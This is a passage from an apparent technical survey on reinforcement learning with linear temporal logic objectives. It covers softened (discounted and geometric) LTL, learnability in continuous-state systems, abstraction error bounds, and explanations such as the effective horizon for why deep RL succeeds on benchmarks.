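Alur and colleagues object that the meaning of nested operators in GLTL is unclear. Yang, Littman and Carbin made it precise in the same year by treating expiry as an extra proposition (*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, 2023). For example, F_θ goal becomes the ordinary formula ¬expired U goal, where "expired" is true at each step with probability θ.

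### Why the softened formulas are learnable

Formulas in both logics are learnable because they are uniformly continuous, the condition from Yang's thesis that Yang and colleagues first proved sufficient in 2023. Stated exactly, it requires that for every ε there is a number of steps H such that

any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

F goal fails this test, like every non-finitary formula, because if two runs both miss the goal for the first H steps, one can still score 1 and the other 0. Under F_λ goal, their scores differ by at most λ^H, which shrinks as H grows. With λ = 0.99, the scores of two runs that agree for the first 299 steps differ by less than 0.05.

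To learn a uniformly continuous objective, the agent can ignore everything after step H. In the proof, the agent receives a single reward at step H, equal to the score its run would get if it continued with an arbitrary fixed ending. Since the score may depend on the whole history, each history is a separate state. An existing PAC algorithm for finite-horizon rewards then finds a near-optimal policy.

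To carry this out, a computer also has to find H and calculate the scores. It can do both if the objective is computable, meaning that a program can read a run step by step and output the score to any desired accuracy. Computability implies uniform continuity because the program must answer after reading finitely many steps, so the steps it hasn't read can change the score only within the allowed error. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An objective that gives 1 to every run except abaabaaab… is not continuous, but it is trivial to learn, because in a finite environment any memoryless policy scores 1.

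"Learnable" here doesn't mean practical. Yang and colleagues drop the requirement that the number of samples be polynomial. With nine states, eight actions and H = 299, there are about 10⁵⁵⁵ possible histories. For GLTL, their proof waits until all operators expire at the same step, which requires

H = log ε / log(1 − θ₁θ₂ …).

With θ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this is about 30,000 steps for two operators and 3 million for three. For discounted LTL, 299 steps are enough when λ = 0.99, regardless of the number of operators.

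If all the operators in a discounted formula share the same discount factor λ, Alur and colleagues give a more practical method, which translates the formula into a reward machine whose total discounted reward equals the formula's value. Any algorithm for discounted reward can then learn the task, using the machine's state as memory. If the discount factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In their example, the agent waits in one state for a random time and then chooses how long to stay in a second state. The best length of stay increases with the first wait, so the agent has to remember how long it waited, which can be arbitrarily long. A near-optimal policy still needs only finite memory.

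### What the softening costs

Consider a robot that has to deliver a box without ever hitting an obstacle, F goal ∧ G ¬obstacle. With λ = 0.99 and θ = 0.01, four possible runs get these scores:

| Run | LTL | Discounted LTL | GLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal at step 100, no obstacle | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| goal at step 200, no obstacle | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| goal at step 100, obstacle at step 300 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
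| goal at step 200, obstacle at step 50 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

A success at step 200 is worth about a third as much as one at step 100. The ranking of policies can change too. A policy that always produces the third run violates the specification, but both logics score it higher than a policy that always produces the second run, which satisfies the specification. Discounted LTL also gives the second and fourth runs the same score. It takes the smaller of the two values, which comes from the late delivery, so the collision doesn't affect the score.

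A larger λ corrects this ranking. With λ = 0.999, discounted LTL gives the second run 0.82 and the third 0.26. But if the third run's collision came at step 3,000 instead of step 300, that unsafe run would score 0.90 and rank above the second again. As with discounted rewards, the right λ depends on the environment. F_λ goal is equivalent to a discounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so in the four-state MDP it can favour the 50% gamble over waiting, which is certain to succeed.

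For patrolling, the difference from LTL is even larger. The discounted value of G_λ F_λ A depends only on the worst gap between visits, with earlier gaps counting for more. Suppose one robot visits A every ten steps forever, starting at step 9, and another does the same for 1,000 steps and then never returns. With λ = 0.99, the worst gap for both robots is the first, so they get exactly the same score, 0.91. Under GLTL, both score about 0.50, and their scores differ by less than a millionth. Under LTL, the first robot scores 1 and the second scores 0.

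A weakness of any uniformly continuous objective is that for every ε there is an H such that a robot that stops patrolling after H steps scores within ε of one that never stops. The designer can choose a λ that makes H longer than the robot's working life, but the agent will then need more samples.

Softening can give a contradictory formula a reasonable score. No run satisfies "p is always true, and at some point p is false", but Alur and colleagues show that the discounted version, G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, has a best value of about 0.5. With λ = 0.99, the agent reaches this value by keeping p true for 69 steps and then making it false. A designer who wrote this formula by mistake might not notice from the score that the task is impossible.

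Many reward schemes for ordinary LTL are softened objectives of this kind. Yang and colleagues prove that Bozkurt and colleagues' two-discount reward is PAC-learnable for any fixed pair of discount factors below 1, and they argue that the same proof method works for several similar schemes. The PAC guarantee applies to the reward and carries over to the formula only in the limit as the discount factors approach 1, which no fixed choice reaches. Yang's thesis defines "limit PAC-learnability" for objectives that a sequence of learnable objectives can approximate. A designer can learn each objective in the sequence to any desired accuracy, but cannot tell how far along the sequence to go without further knowledge of the environment.

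## What changes when the state is continuous?

The guarantees for finite environments depend on counting how often each action leads from one state to another. A robot whose position can be any real number makes such counting impossible. Consider a robot on a line whose position x changes at every step according to

x′ = x + u + w,

where u is the move that the agent chooses and w is a random push. The push has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. The robot is safe while x is between −1 and 1.

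### What the agent can no longer count

The sample bounds for finite environments grow with the number of states, which is now infinite. For example, Perez and colleagues' algorithm needs k samples of each state-action pair, but this robot has probability 0 of returning to exactly the same position.

The smallest transition probability p_min also loses its meaning. Each individual next position has probability 0. Only ranges of positions have positive probabilities, and these get arbitrarily close to 0 as the ranges get narrower, so they have no positive minimum.

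A graph search finds the end components of a finite environment. In a continuous environment, the agent would need to find a set of positions, and an action for each, that keep it in the set with probability 1. There are infinitely many candidates, and samples can't confirm that a set has no exit. A run may also never settle into a set of positions that it keeps revisiting, as when a robot moves one metre to the right at every step.

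There may be no best policy. Suppose the agent picks a number u from 0 to 1. It succeeds with probability 1 − u if u is positive, but always fails if u is 0. A smaller positive u is always better, so no choice is best. Several convergence proofs for finite environments rely on a gap between the best and the next best policy, and no such gap exists here.

Researchers therefore make assumptions about the transition probabilities themselves:

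| Condition | Meaning | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz transitions | for states a distance d apart, the distributions of the next state differ by at most H·d, for some constant H | what the agent learns in one state is nearly right for its neighbours |
| Noise with a density | no single next state has positive probability | the chance of landing in a region changes gradually as the robot's aim shifts, even near the region's edge |
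| Bounded disturbance | the random push never exceeds a fixed size | there can be sets that the agent never leaves |

### What noise does to the objective

One policy for the robot on the line cancels x by choosing u = −x, so the next position is the push w. The robot then leaves the safe range only if the push exceeds four standard deviations. A second policy steers to 0.25, which is three standard deviations from the upper edge.

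| | Steer to 0 | Steer to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of leaving, per step | 0.00006 | 0.00135 |
| Safe for 10 steps | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Safe for 1,000 steps | 94% | 26% |
| Safe forever | 0 | 0 |

No policy has a lower risk per step than the first one, so every policy has probability 0 of satisfying G safe. All policies are therefore optimal under the logical objective, including one that drives straight out of the safe range. An algorithm that collects no data and returns an arbitrary policy would meet the PAC guarantee in this environment. Over a finite horizon, however, the first policy is clearly better.

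The noise also prevents the jump in survival probability seen in the two-room example, because the danger is never exactly 0. For tasks that a run eventually settles, this makes the satisfaction probability meaningful and stable. Suppose the robot has to reach the stretch between 0.5 and 1 without first leaving the safe range. If it always steers to the same point, its success probability is s/(s + f), where s is the chance of landing in the target at each step and f is the chance of leaving the safe range. The probability is 99.7% for steering to 0, 99.1% for 0.25 and 95.4% for 0.5. Steering to 0 works best of the three because the robot can wait for the noise to push it into the target. If the standard deviation were 0.26 instead of 0.25, the probability for steering to 0 would drop only to 99.6%.

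A designer can even use the noise to calculate a time limit, which in a finite environment has to be known in advance. Whatever the agent does, each step takes the robot out of the safe range with probability at least 0.00006. The task is therefore still undecided after 47,300 steps with probability at most 0.05, so stopping then lowers any policy's success probability by at most 0.05. The designer still has to know how strong the noise is, because with a standard deviation of 0.1 the same argument gives a time limit of about 2 × 10²³ steps.

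A bounded disturbance, such as a push uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, has the opposite effects. A robot that steers to 0 now stays safe forever, so G safe is a meaningful objective again. But the jump in satisfaction probability also returns. The probability is 1 if the robot steers to 0.5, but 0 if it steers to 0.501, because it then has a 0.001 chance of becoming unsafe at each step.

Data may not reveal which kind of noise the robot faces. Suppose the safe range is from −2 to 2, and compare the Gaussian push with one that is identical except that it never exceeds 2 in size. Steering to 0 satisfies G safe with probability 1 under the bounded push, but with probability 0 under the Gaussian one. The two pushes differ only about once in 8 × 10¹⁴ steps, so whether lasting safety is possible depends on events too rare for any experiment to detect.

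### Dividing the space into cells

The most direct way to reuse finite-state results is to divide the space into small cells. Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, do this for formulas that a finite run can confirm, with a time limit of T steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells of diameter at most δ and choose a representative point in each.
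2. Show the agent only the representative point of the cell it is in.
3. Track the formula with an automaton, and give a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts.
4. Run an ordinary algorithm for finite MDPs, such as Q-learning.

The cells define a finite MDP, called an abstraction, in which the agent always sits exactly on a representative point. Nobody has to compute its transition probabilities. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the abstraction and in the real system differ by at most

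ε = T · δ · H · L,

where H is the Lipschitz constant and L is the size (length, area or volume) of the region that the formula concerns. Moving the agent to the representative point changes the density of each next state by at most δ·H. Adding this up over the region gives the factor L, and the errors of T steps add up to give the factor T. A learner that finds the best policy for the abstraction is within 2ε of the best for the real system.

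The designer doesn't need to know the dynamics, only an upper bound on H. For linear systems with independent Gaussian noise, Lavaei and colleagues give

H = Σ 2|a_ij| / (σ_i √(2π)),

where a_ij are the coefficients of the linear motion and σ_i the standard deviations of the noise. This H already measures the total change in the distribution, so the factor L is unnecessary, and the errors they report in their experiments equal T·δ·H. The formula also shows why the method needs noise: as σ_i approaches 0, H grows without limit. If the designer can't derive H, Lavaei and colleagues suggest estimating it from sample runs, but then the guarantee is only as good as the estimate.

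For the robot on the line, H is 3.19. Getting within 0.1 of the optimum (ε = 0.05) over 10 steps requires about 1,300 cells, each about 0.0016 wide. The table extends this to robots that move in several dimensions, with an independent push and a safe range from −1 to 1 in each dimension. In n dimensions, H is n times as large, and the side of a cell is its diameter divided by √n.

| Dimensions | Cells for 10 steps | Cells for 1,000 steps |
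|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 130,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 7 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁴ |

Learning avoids storing a probability for every pair of cells, but the agent still needs a value for every cell and action.

Lavaei and colleagues tested the method on two one-dimensional systems. In the first, a heater with ten settings has to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for ten steps. With cells 0.01 °C wide and a million training episodes, Q-learning estimated a success probability of 0.970, compared with a computed optimum of 0.975 for the abstraction. The error bound was 0.25, which guarantees only that the true optimum is at least 0.73. With cells 0.2 °C wide, the estimate was 0.973, but the bound was 4.9, too large to guarantee anything. The second system, a traffic-light example, depends less strongly on its current state, and its bound was a useful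 0.016 with the smallest cells. The estimate was 0.986 with the smallest cells and 0.9999 with the largest, because coarse tables need less training. Smaller cells therefore tighten the bound, but Q-learning does worse with them when the amount of training is fixed.

For a car model with seven state dimensions, the paper uses DDPG, a deep learning algorithm, instead of dividing the state space into cells, and trains a controller to steer around an obstacle on a highway. It shows 100 simulated runs of the trained controller, but the error bound doesn't cover them.

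Even for small systems, the proof has a gap. It assumes that the agent's observations come from the finite abstraction. The real system's next state depends on its exact position in the cell, so this assumption holds only if the simulator moves the system to the cell's representative point after every step.

The time limit T can't simply be removed either. Suppose the push is again uniform, cells are 0.01 wide, and the agent steers to 0.5, treating the midpoint of its cell as its position. In the abstraction, the robot never gets beyond 1, so it satisfies G safe with probability 1. The real robot may be up to 0.005 to the right of the midpoint, so it overshoots 1 with probability about 0.001 per step. Without a time limit, its probability of satisfying G safe is therefore 0. Smaller cells make exits rarer but don't change either satisfaction probability.

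### Keeping the infinite horizon

Kazemi and Soudjani (2020), in *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, use no cells and allow every LTL formula. They extend Hahn and colleagues' coin toss, which sends the agent to a sink with probability 1 − ζ at each accepting visit. The probability of reaching the sink is never below the satisfaction probability, and it exceeds it by at most

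(1 − ζ) · τ,

where τ is the largest expected number of accepting visits in runs that make only finitely many. In a finite environment τ is always finite. In a continuous one, Kazemi and Soudjani have to assume it.

The counterexample has states 1, 2, 3 and so on. From state n, the agent falls back to state 1 with probability 1/n and stays there forever; otherwise it moves to n + 1. It starts in state 2, and all states from 3 upwards are accepting. The agent eventually falls back with probability 1, so the satisfaction probability is 0. But the expected number of accepting visits before the fall is infinite. The probability of reaching the added sink is 0.037 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.0059 for ζ = 0.999. (The paper's formula gives slightly higher values because it counts one visit too many.) This error still goes to 0 as ζ approaches 1, but more slowly than 1 − ζ, so no constant τ works.

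Since nobody knows τ in an unknown environment, Kazemi and Soudjani also apply the coin toss to the negated formula. This overestimates the probability of failure, so subtracting the estimate from 1 gives a lower bound on the probability of success that doesn't involve τ.

The method was tested on a cart with a pole. The cart must reach a target stretch of the track while always staying on the track and keeping the pole within 12 degrees of upright. A standard deep learning algorithm learned nothing useful in 24 hours, but it succeeded in 44 minutes when the target started as the whole track and was then shrunk in two stages. The learned lower bound on the satisfaction probability was 0.953. All 50,000 test runs reached the target, but 515 of them, about 1%, left the track or dropped the pole. The paper concludes that the true satisfaction probability is at least 0.975.

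For the formula as written, that probability is 0. The noise in the pole's angular velocity is Gaussian, so at every step there is some chance of a push that knocks the pole over no matter what the agent does. The high figures are possible because training episodes ended after 500 steps. If the test runs had the same length, a failure rate of 1% means the pole stays up for about 48,000 steps on average. This controller is good, but under the formula it has the same value as one that drops the pole immediately.

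The coin toss can be more informative than the formula here. For the robot on the line, with the specification G safe and ζ = 0.999, steering to 0 scores 0.94 and steering to 0.25 scores 0.43. Each score is the probability that the robot stays safe until a random time, 1,000 steps away on average. The scores are very inaccurate estimates of the satisfaction probability, but they rank the two policies sensibly.

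In the second test, a boat has to cross a river with a random current and reach a quay. This task has no requirement that lasts forever, so the probability of satisfying it can be high. All 50,000 test runs from one starting point succeeded, which is consistent with a learned lower bound of 0.981.

The theorems concern the effect of ζ, and don't show that a neural network finds the best policy for a given ζ. Kazemi and Soudjani also say that whether an optimal policy exists in their setting is an open problem, although near-optimal policies do exist.

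### A guarantee stated for continuous MDPs

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) makes the broadest claim. It presents an algorithm for unknown MDPs with continuous states and actions, and states that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm's policies satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability.

Their automaton has several accepting sets, and a run has to visit each of them infinitely often. For the patrolling robot, there is one set for A and one for B. The program keeps a list, called the accepting frontier, of the sets still to be visited. The agent earns a reward for visiting a set on the list, and the program then crosses that set off. When the program crosses off the last set, it puts all the others back, so the robot earns nothing for visiting A twice in a row. The policy's input includes the automaton's state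 but not the list, so that state has to show which sets are left. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that it does for the automata they use.

As in eventual discounting, the discount factor η applies only at rewarded steps, so a run with N rewards has a score proportional to 1 − η^N.

For continuous states, the algorithm trains a separate neural network for each automaton state. A single network that took the automaton state as an input did poorly. With discrete actions, the networks learn from a stored batch of experience (neural fitted Q-iteration). With continuous actions, each automaton state has one network that chooses actions and another that evaluates them.

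The continuous experiments include five tasks for a simulated Mars rover and one for a cart with a pole. In the longest rover task, the agent had to visit twelve targets in order and avoid unsafe areas. It learned this in 17,000 episodes, while a version with a Rabin automaton ran out of time. In the cart task, the agent learned in 100 episodes to move back and forth between two areas without dropping the pole.

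For most of the small finite environments, a model checker computed the true optimal probability, and the learned estimates were usually close to it. The largest error was on a slippery grid, where the estimate was 0.735 and the optimum was 0.972. The continuous tasks have no such check. Hasanbeig and colleagues report the agent's own estimate, about 0.99, for two of the rover tasks. They report no probability for the other three rover tasks or the cart.

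A theorem guarantees that, for some η close enough to 1, a policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. The proof fixes a policy and divides the states into transient states and finitely many recurrent classes, which are closed sets of states that a run keeps revisiting. This division always exists in a finite environment, but it can fail when the state is continuous, because a robot can drift away forever without entering a recurrent class.

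The proof also compares one policy at a time with the optimum as η approaches 1. With infinitely many policies, there may be no η that is large enough for all of them. Suppose a robot has to visit A infinitely often. It can take a route that lets it patrol forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck at once. Or it can choose a speed u between 0 and 1, complete 1/u laps (rounded down), and then break down permanently. For η = 0.99, a speed that allows 230 laps scores more than the route's 0.9, although the robot is certain to fail. For every η below 1, some speed outscores the route, so the theorem can't hold for all continuous MDPs. Kazemi and Soudjani's assumption excludes this example because the expected number of visits before a breakdown has no upper limit.

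The neural network version also departs from the theorem by adding small random rewards at every step to break symmetries between the network's weights. The proof assumes a reward of exactly 0 outside the accepting sets. Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge that convergence guarantees for neural networks are not well developed, and they treat the size of the resulting error as outside their scope. Lavaei and colleagues described the theoretical guarantees in an earlier version of the paper as limited to finite MDPs and its continuous results as empirical, which is still the safest reading.

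Shao's thesis proves optimality only for discrete states and actions, and lists the extension to continuous ones as an open problem. Shao says the extension is difficult because only an infinite run can satisfy an LTL formula, and suggests that a finite abstraction might help. But the error bound of Lavaei and colleagues grows in proportion to the number of steps, so an abstraction would need some further property to work for an unbounded formula. One candidate is a guarantee that runs settle within a known time, which the Gaussian noise provides for the robot that has to reach its target inside a bounded range.

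## Which features of realistic tasks could explain the success?

Alur and colleagues suggested that realistic environments have additional structure that makes learning possible, but did not say what it is. A good candidate has to explain both why the rare transitions behind the impossibility proofs do so little harm and why agents that explore mostly at random find a reward at all. Most candidates explain only one.

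### Goals are close

In many robot tasks, a good policy either reaches its goal within a few hundred steps or never reaches it. The expected conditional distance is then small, so cutting runs off at a fixed length loses little and makes the task finitary.

For tasks that a finite run can complete, the published success rates nearly prove that some fast policy is close to optimal. No satisfaction probability exceeds 1, so if a policy succeeds in 98% of runs before the cut-off, slower policies can gain at most 2 percentage points. DeepLTL's success rates of 90–98% on finite tasks in ZoneEnv therefore mean that some fast policy is within about 0.1 of the best possible satisfaction probability. But researchers pick tasks that fit into their runs, so these rates are little evidence about robots outside the benchmarks, and none about patrolling or lasting safety.

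A close goal can still be hard to find. In the task that rewards only one particular sequence of 20 actions, any mistake leads to a dead end, so random exploration would almost never reach the goal. R-MAX, an algorithm that deliberately seeks out untried actions, would need at most about 3,500 steps. This limit is the number of states times the number of actions times the length of a run, a bound quoted in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023). Most deep learning agents explore more like the random agent than like R-MAX, so the closeness of the goal cannot fully explain their success.

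### Agents meet the traps early

Rare traps are dangerous because an agent can finish training without meeting them. In realistic tasks, traps may be so common that the agent meets them repeatedly and learns to avoid them.

Training for 15 million steps in runs of 1,000 steps gives 15,000 runs. If the agent falls into a trap in one run out of 3,000, it has a 99% chance of meeting that trap at least once during training. A trap rarer than this in both training and testing lowers the measured success rate by less than 0.04 percentage points. So a benchmark trap is either common enough to learn from or too rare to noticeably affect the score, except in a middle range where the agent meets it too few times to learn to avoid it.

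The evidence that important traps are not rare is indirect. The forbidden zones in navigation benchmarks are large, and a robot that moves at random probably drives into one quickly, but researchers put those zones there. An experimenter could test the claim in a given environment by running a trained policy for a million steps instead of a thousand and checking what causes the violations. If most come from events that never occurred in training, the important traps in that environment were rare.

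### Good policies are much better than bad ones

Policies are easy to compare when their success rates differ by a wide margin. A few dozen runs can distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 50%, while distinguishing 90% from 89% takes thousands. Palasamudram and colleagues use this margin to determine when their algorithm starts to return only optimal policies.

But in the mirrored environments of Yang and colleagues, the margin between policies is as wide as possible, from certain success to certain failure, no matter how small the exit probability p is. A wide margin is therefore not enough to explain the success.

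It is more informative to look at how much a single mistake lowers the probability of success. If the agent takes the wrong action once and the right one from then on, it fails only if that one step ends the wait, so the mistake lowers the probability of success by p. With p = 0.000001, each mistake makes almost no difference, yet an agent that keeps making it is certain to fail.

A wide gap between the best policy and the next best isn't necessary either. Continuous environments usually have no gap at all, because a robot that steers a hundredth of a degree off the best course does almost as well, yet agents still learn tasks in these environments. Having many policies that are nearly as good as the best one may even help.

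### Little is left to chance

In a deterministic environment, every transition has probability 1, so trying an action once in a state reveals its only possible outcome there. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that many common benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so. The standard Atari games start in one of only 30 states and involve no chance after that. The simulator behind the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of robot control tasks, is deterministic once the starting state is fixed.

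Even so, a deterministic simulator with continuous states can contain the same difficulty as the mirrored environments, because its starting state can be random. Suppose the state includes a number x, chosen at random between 0 and 1. At each step x doubles and loses its whole part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. The agent leaves the waiting state only when x is below p, and its action then decides whether it goes to the goal or a trap. Nothing is random after the start, but the exit is as rare as in the mirrored environments.

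*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested directly how much determinism matters. It made 155 deterministic environments random by repeating the agent's previous action with probability 25% at each step. PPO solved 95 of the original environments and 96 of the random versions, while DQN, another standard deep learning algorithm, dropped from 117 to 76. PPO's result shows that deep reinforcement learning can succeed without determinism. But an event with probability 25% is not rare, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when success depends on a one-in-a-million event.

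### Subgoals and distances guide the search

If a task has three subgoals and random exploration achieves each in 1% of attempts, it completes all three in one attempt in a million. An agent that gets a reward for each subgoal can learn them one after another, in about 300 attempts plus the time needed to learn each step. A reward for getting closer to a subgoal helps in the same way. This candidate explanation covers how agents find rewards and has the strongest experimental support, including the sharp drop in success when Manganaris and colleagues removed hindsight replay.

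Subgoals can also mislead. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to pass through a middle region on its way to a goal. Part of that region is a trap, so a policy that enters at the nearest point achieves its subgoal but may never get out.

Their system, AutoSpec, repairs such specifications automatically. It works on the graphs of regions and subtasks that DiRL builds from SpectRL tasks. When the policy for a subtask succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec examines sample runs and tries up to four changes in order:

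1. It shrinks the target to the part that runs actually reach, and marks places where runs failed as unsafe.
2. It adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs.
3. It restricts the starting region to the side from which runs tend to succeed.
4. It adds a detour through another region in the graph.

After each change it trains a new policy, and it keeps the first change that lifts the success rate above the threshold. Ambadkar and colleagues built a small navigation test for each kind of problem:

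| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| part of the goal region is a trap | smaller target | 15% | 85% |
| the shortest route uses a dangerous passage | larger unsafe region | 30% | 75% |
| the route is too long for one policy | waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| some starting points are hopeless | smaller starting region | 40% | 80% |

In a building with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from nearly 0 to about 60%. When the walls and the positions of the regions were randomised, the rate rose from about 20% to about 60%. AutoSpec also trained four to seven extra policies and took 390 seconds instead of 240, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training.

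AutoSpec failed with LSTS, an algorithm that spreads its exploration over all subtasks at once. Refinement can make success reliable only if the agent already succeeds occasionally. With LSTS, the agent never completed the later subtasks, so there were no successful runs to learn from.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original one. The converse doesn't hold, so a refinement may exclude the best policy. For example, if early runs reach only the near side of a target, the refinement excludes the far side, even if it would have been a better place to continue from. They leave infinite-horizon specifications to future work, so their experiments don't show that refinement helps with patrolling.

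### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a single number that predicts how hard an environment is for agents that explore at random. They started from a very simple algorithm called GORP. To choose its first action, GORP tries every possible sequence of k actions, continues each one with random actions until the end of the run, and repeats this m times. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward, then chooses the second action in the same way, and so on. With A actions and runs of T steps, this takes

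T² · Aᵏ · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

steps in total. The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which GORP finds an optimal policy with probability at least 1/2. It replaces the full length of the run in the exponent, since the worst-case bound is about T · A^T / 2.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, where the agent has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

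The effective horizon can be short even if the only reward comes at the end. Suppose the final reward is the number of correct actions the agent took. Each correct action raises the average reward of the random runs that follow it, so GORP can detect it immediately. In the lock with 20 actions, by contrast, a correct action almost never leads to a reward unless all the others are correct too, so the effective horizon is about as long as the run.

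To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic environments from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen benchmark and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds. For each one, a program listed every state, up to tens of millions. In 104 of them, an agent can act optimally by choosing, at every step, the action that would be best if all later actions were random. PPO solved 77% of these 104 environments but only 29% of the others.

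They then compared the effective horizon with older bounds. One assumes the agent must try every action in every state by moving at random. Another, the effective planning window, counts how many steps ahead the agent must look if it ignores all later rewards. The table shows how well each bound predicts the number of steps PPO needs and how often it correctly predicts whether PPO succeeds within five million steps. The last column gives the correlation for DQN.

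| Bound | Correlation, PPO | Typical error, PPO | Correct predictions, PPO | Correlation, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | factor of 70 billion | 63% | 0.15 |
| Trying everything at random | 0.35 | factor of 6 million | 72% | 0.27 |
| Planning window | 0.69 | factor of 110,000 | 75% | 0.58 |
| Deliberate exploration (R-MAX) | 0.26 | factor of 20 | 67% | 0.31 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | factor of 31 | 86% | 0.74 |

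Always predicting success would be right 61% of the time, so the worst-case bound is almost useless here. The effective horizon and DQN's results predict PPO's results about equally well. The percentages slightly overstate the accuracy of every bound because each bound uses the threshold that works best on the same 155 environments used to test it.

The evidence on reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the best policy, is weaker. In 77 modified gridworlds, the correlation between the changes predicted by the effective horizon and the actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the planning window did better, with a correlation of 0.70. Laidlaw and colleagues nonetheless write that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping in these gridworlds.

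In random environments, GORP fails because it learns a fixed list of actions. The stochastic version of the theory uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each action leads to if all later actions are random, and then improves these estimates by looking a few steps ahead. The effective horizon becomes the smallest value of

k + log_A(1/Δ_k²),

where looking k steps ahead must be enough to find the best action, and Δ_k is the smallest difference between the estimated values of the best and next best actions in any state.

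Laidlaw and colleagues tested the resulting algorithm, SQIRL, on the random versions of the BRIDGE environments. It solved 69 of them. It solved 85% of those that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. The number of steps it needed had a correlation of 0.83 with the number PPO needed. This evidence is less direct than the first study's, because it compares one algorithm with another rather than with a bound computed in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned k and m separately for each environment.

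This version of the effective horizon also accounts for rare transitions. In the mirrored environments with a time limit, the right action is better than the wrong one by exactly p at every step, even if all later actions are random. The effective horizon is therefore 1 + log₂(1/p²), which is about 21 for p = 0.001 and 41 for p = 0.000001. It overstates the difficulty, because 2^H grows like 1/p² while the number of samples needed grows only like 1/p. But it reflects both how rare the important events are and how likely random exploration is to find a reward, and an explanation has to cover both.

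The effective horizon doesn't yet explain success on LTL tasks. BRIDGE contains no such tasks, and the theory assumes a finite list of actions and runs of fixed length. Calculating the effective horizon exactly also requires a complete table of the environment, which doesn't exist for a robot with continuous states.

### Gaps between actions

The cost of a single mistake has a standard name, the suboptimality gap:

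Δ(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V*(s) is the best value achievable from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. Gap-dependent bounds use these numbers instead of assuming the worst. An agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to recognise a bad action, and each bad choice costs Δ, so the total loss from that action is about 1/Δ.

The number of runs needed also depends on how often the agent can reach each state. In Steier's bound, each action contributes 1/Δ² times the probability of reaching its state, which can't be right as written. Suppose the only decision comes in a state that the agent reaches in one run out of 1,000, and a mistake there lowers the value by Δ = 1. The formula gives about a thousandth of a run, but the agent needs about 1,000 runs just to see the state once. Rare states should increase the number of runs, unless they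 are so rare that the agent can ignore them.

The newest bounds are in Zhang, Xue and Zheng (2026), in *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning*. They concern regret, the total shortfall during learning, for runs of H steps. In the worst case, regret grows with the square root of the training time. With a positive gap, it grows only logarithmically. An earlier bound of this kind was proportional to

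H⁶ · |S| · |A| / Δ_min,

where Δ_min is the smallest positive gap. For deterministic environments, Zhang and colleagues improve this to

H^(16/3) · |S| · |A| / Δ_min^(1/3),

leaving out logarithms. If the smallest gap becomes a thousand times smaller, the earlier bound becomes a thousand times larger and the new one only ten times. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that determinism makes learning easier. But for H = 1,000, the first factor of the new bound alone is 10¹⁶, so it can't explain why 15 million steps are enough.

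### What a little noise would do

Perhaps the counterexamples are hard only because someone chose their probabilities carefully. Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to explain why a standard optimisation algorithm is fast in practice, makes this idea precise. An adversary chooses the worst environment it can, and the environment's probabilities are then changed slightly at random. If an algorithm does well on average over these random changes, whatever environment the adversary chose, then hard cases are unlikely to arise by accident.

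Christ and Yannakakis (2022), in *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish noise that changes only the nonzero transition probabilities from full perturbation, which also changes the zeros and so makes every transition possible. Under full perturbation, every policy reaches the target with probability 1, and in their words "the problem has disappeared". Every policy also eventually violates G ¬q. Full perturbation therefore removes the counterexample, but only by making all policies equally good for either formula.

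Changing even a single transition probability from 0 to a tiny positive number can create a new hard case. In the example by Wagner and colleagues, the agent chooses between a 50% gamble and a target it may be unable to revisit. Noise could raise the probability of a return to the target from 0 to one in a million. The gamble would then no longer be the better choice, but the agent would have to learn this from returns, which it would hardly ever see.

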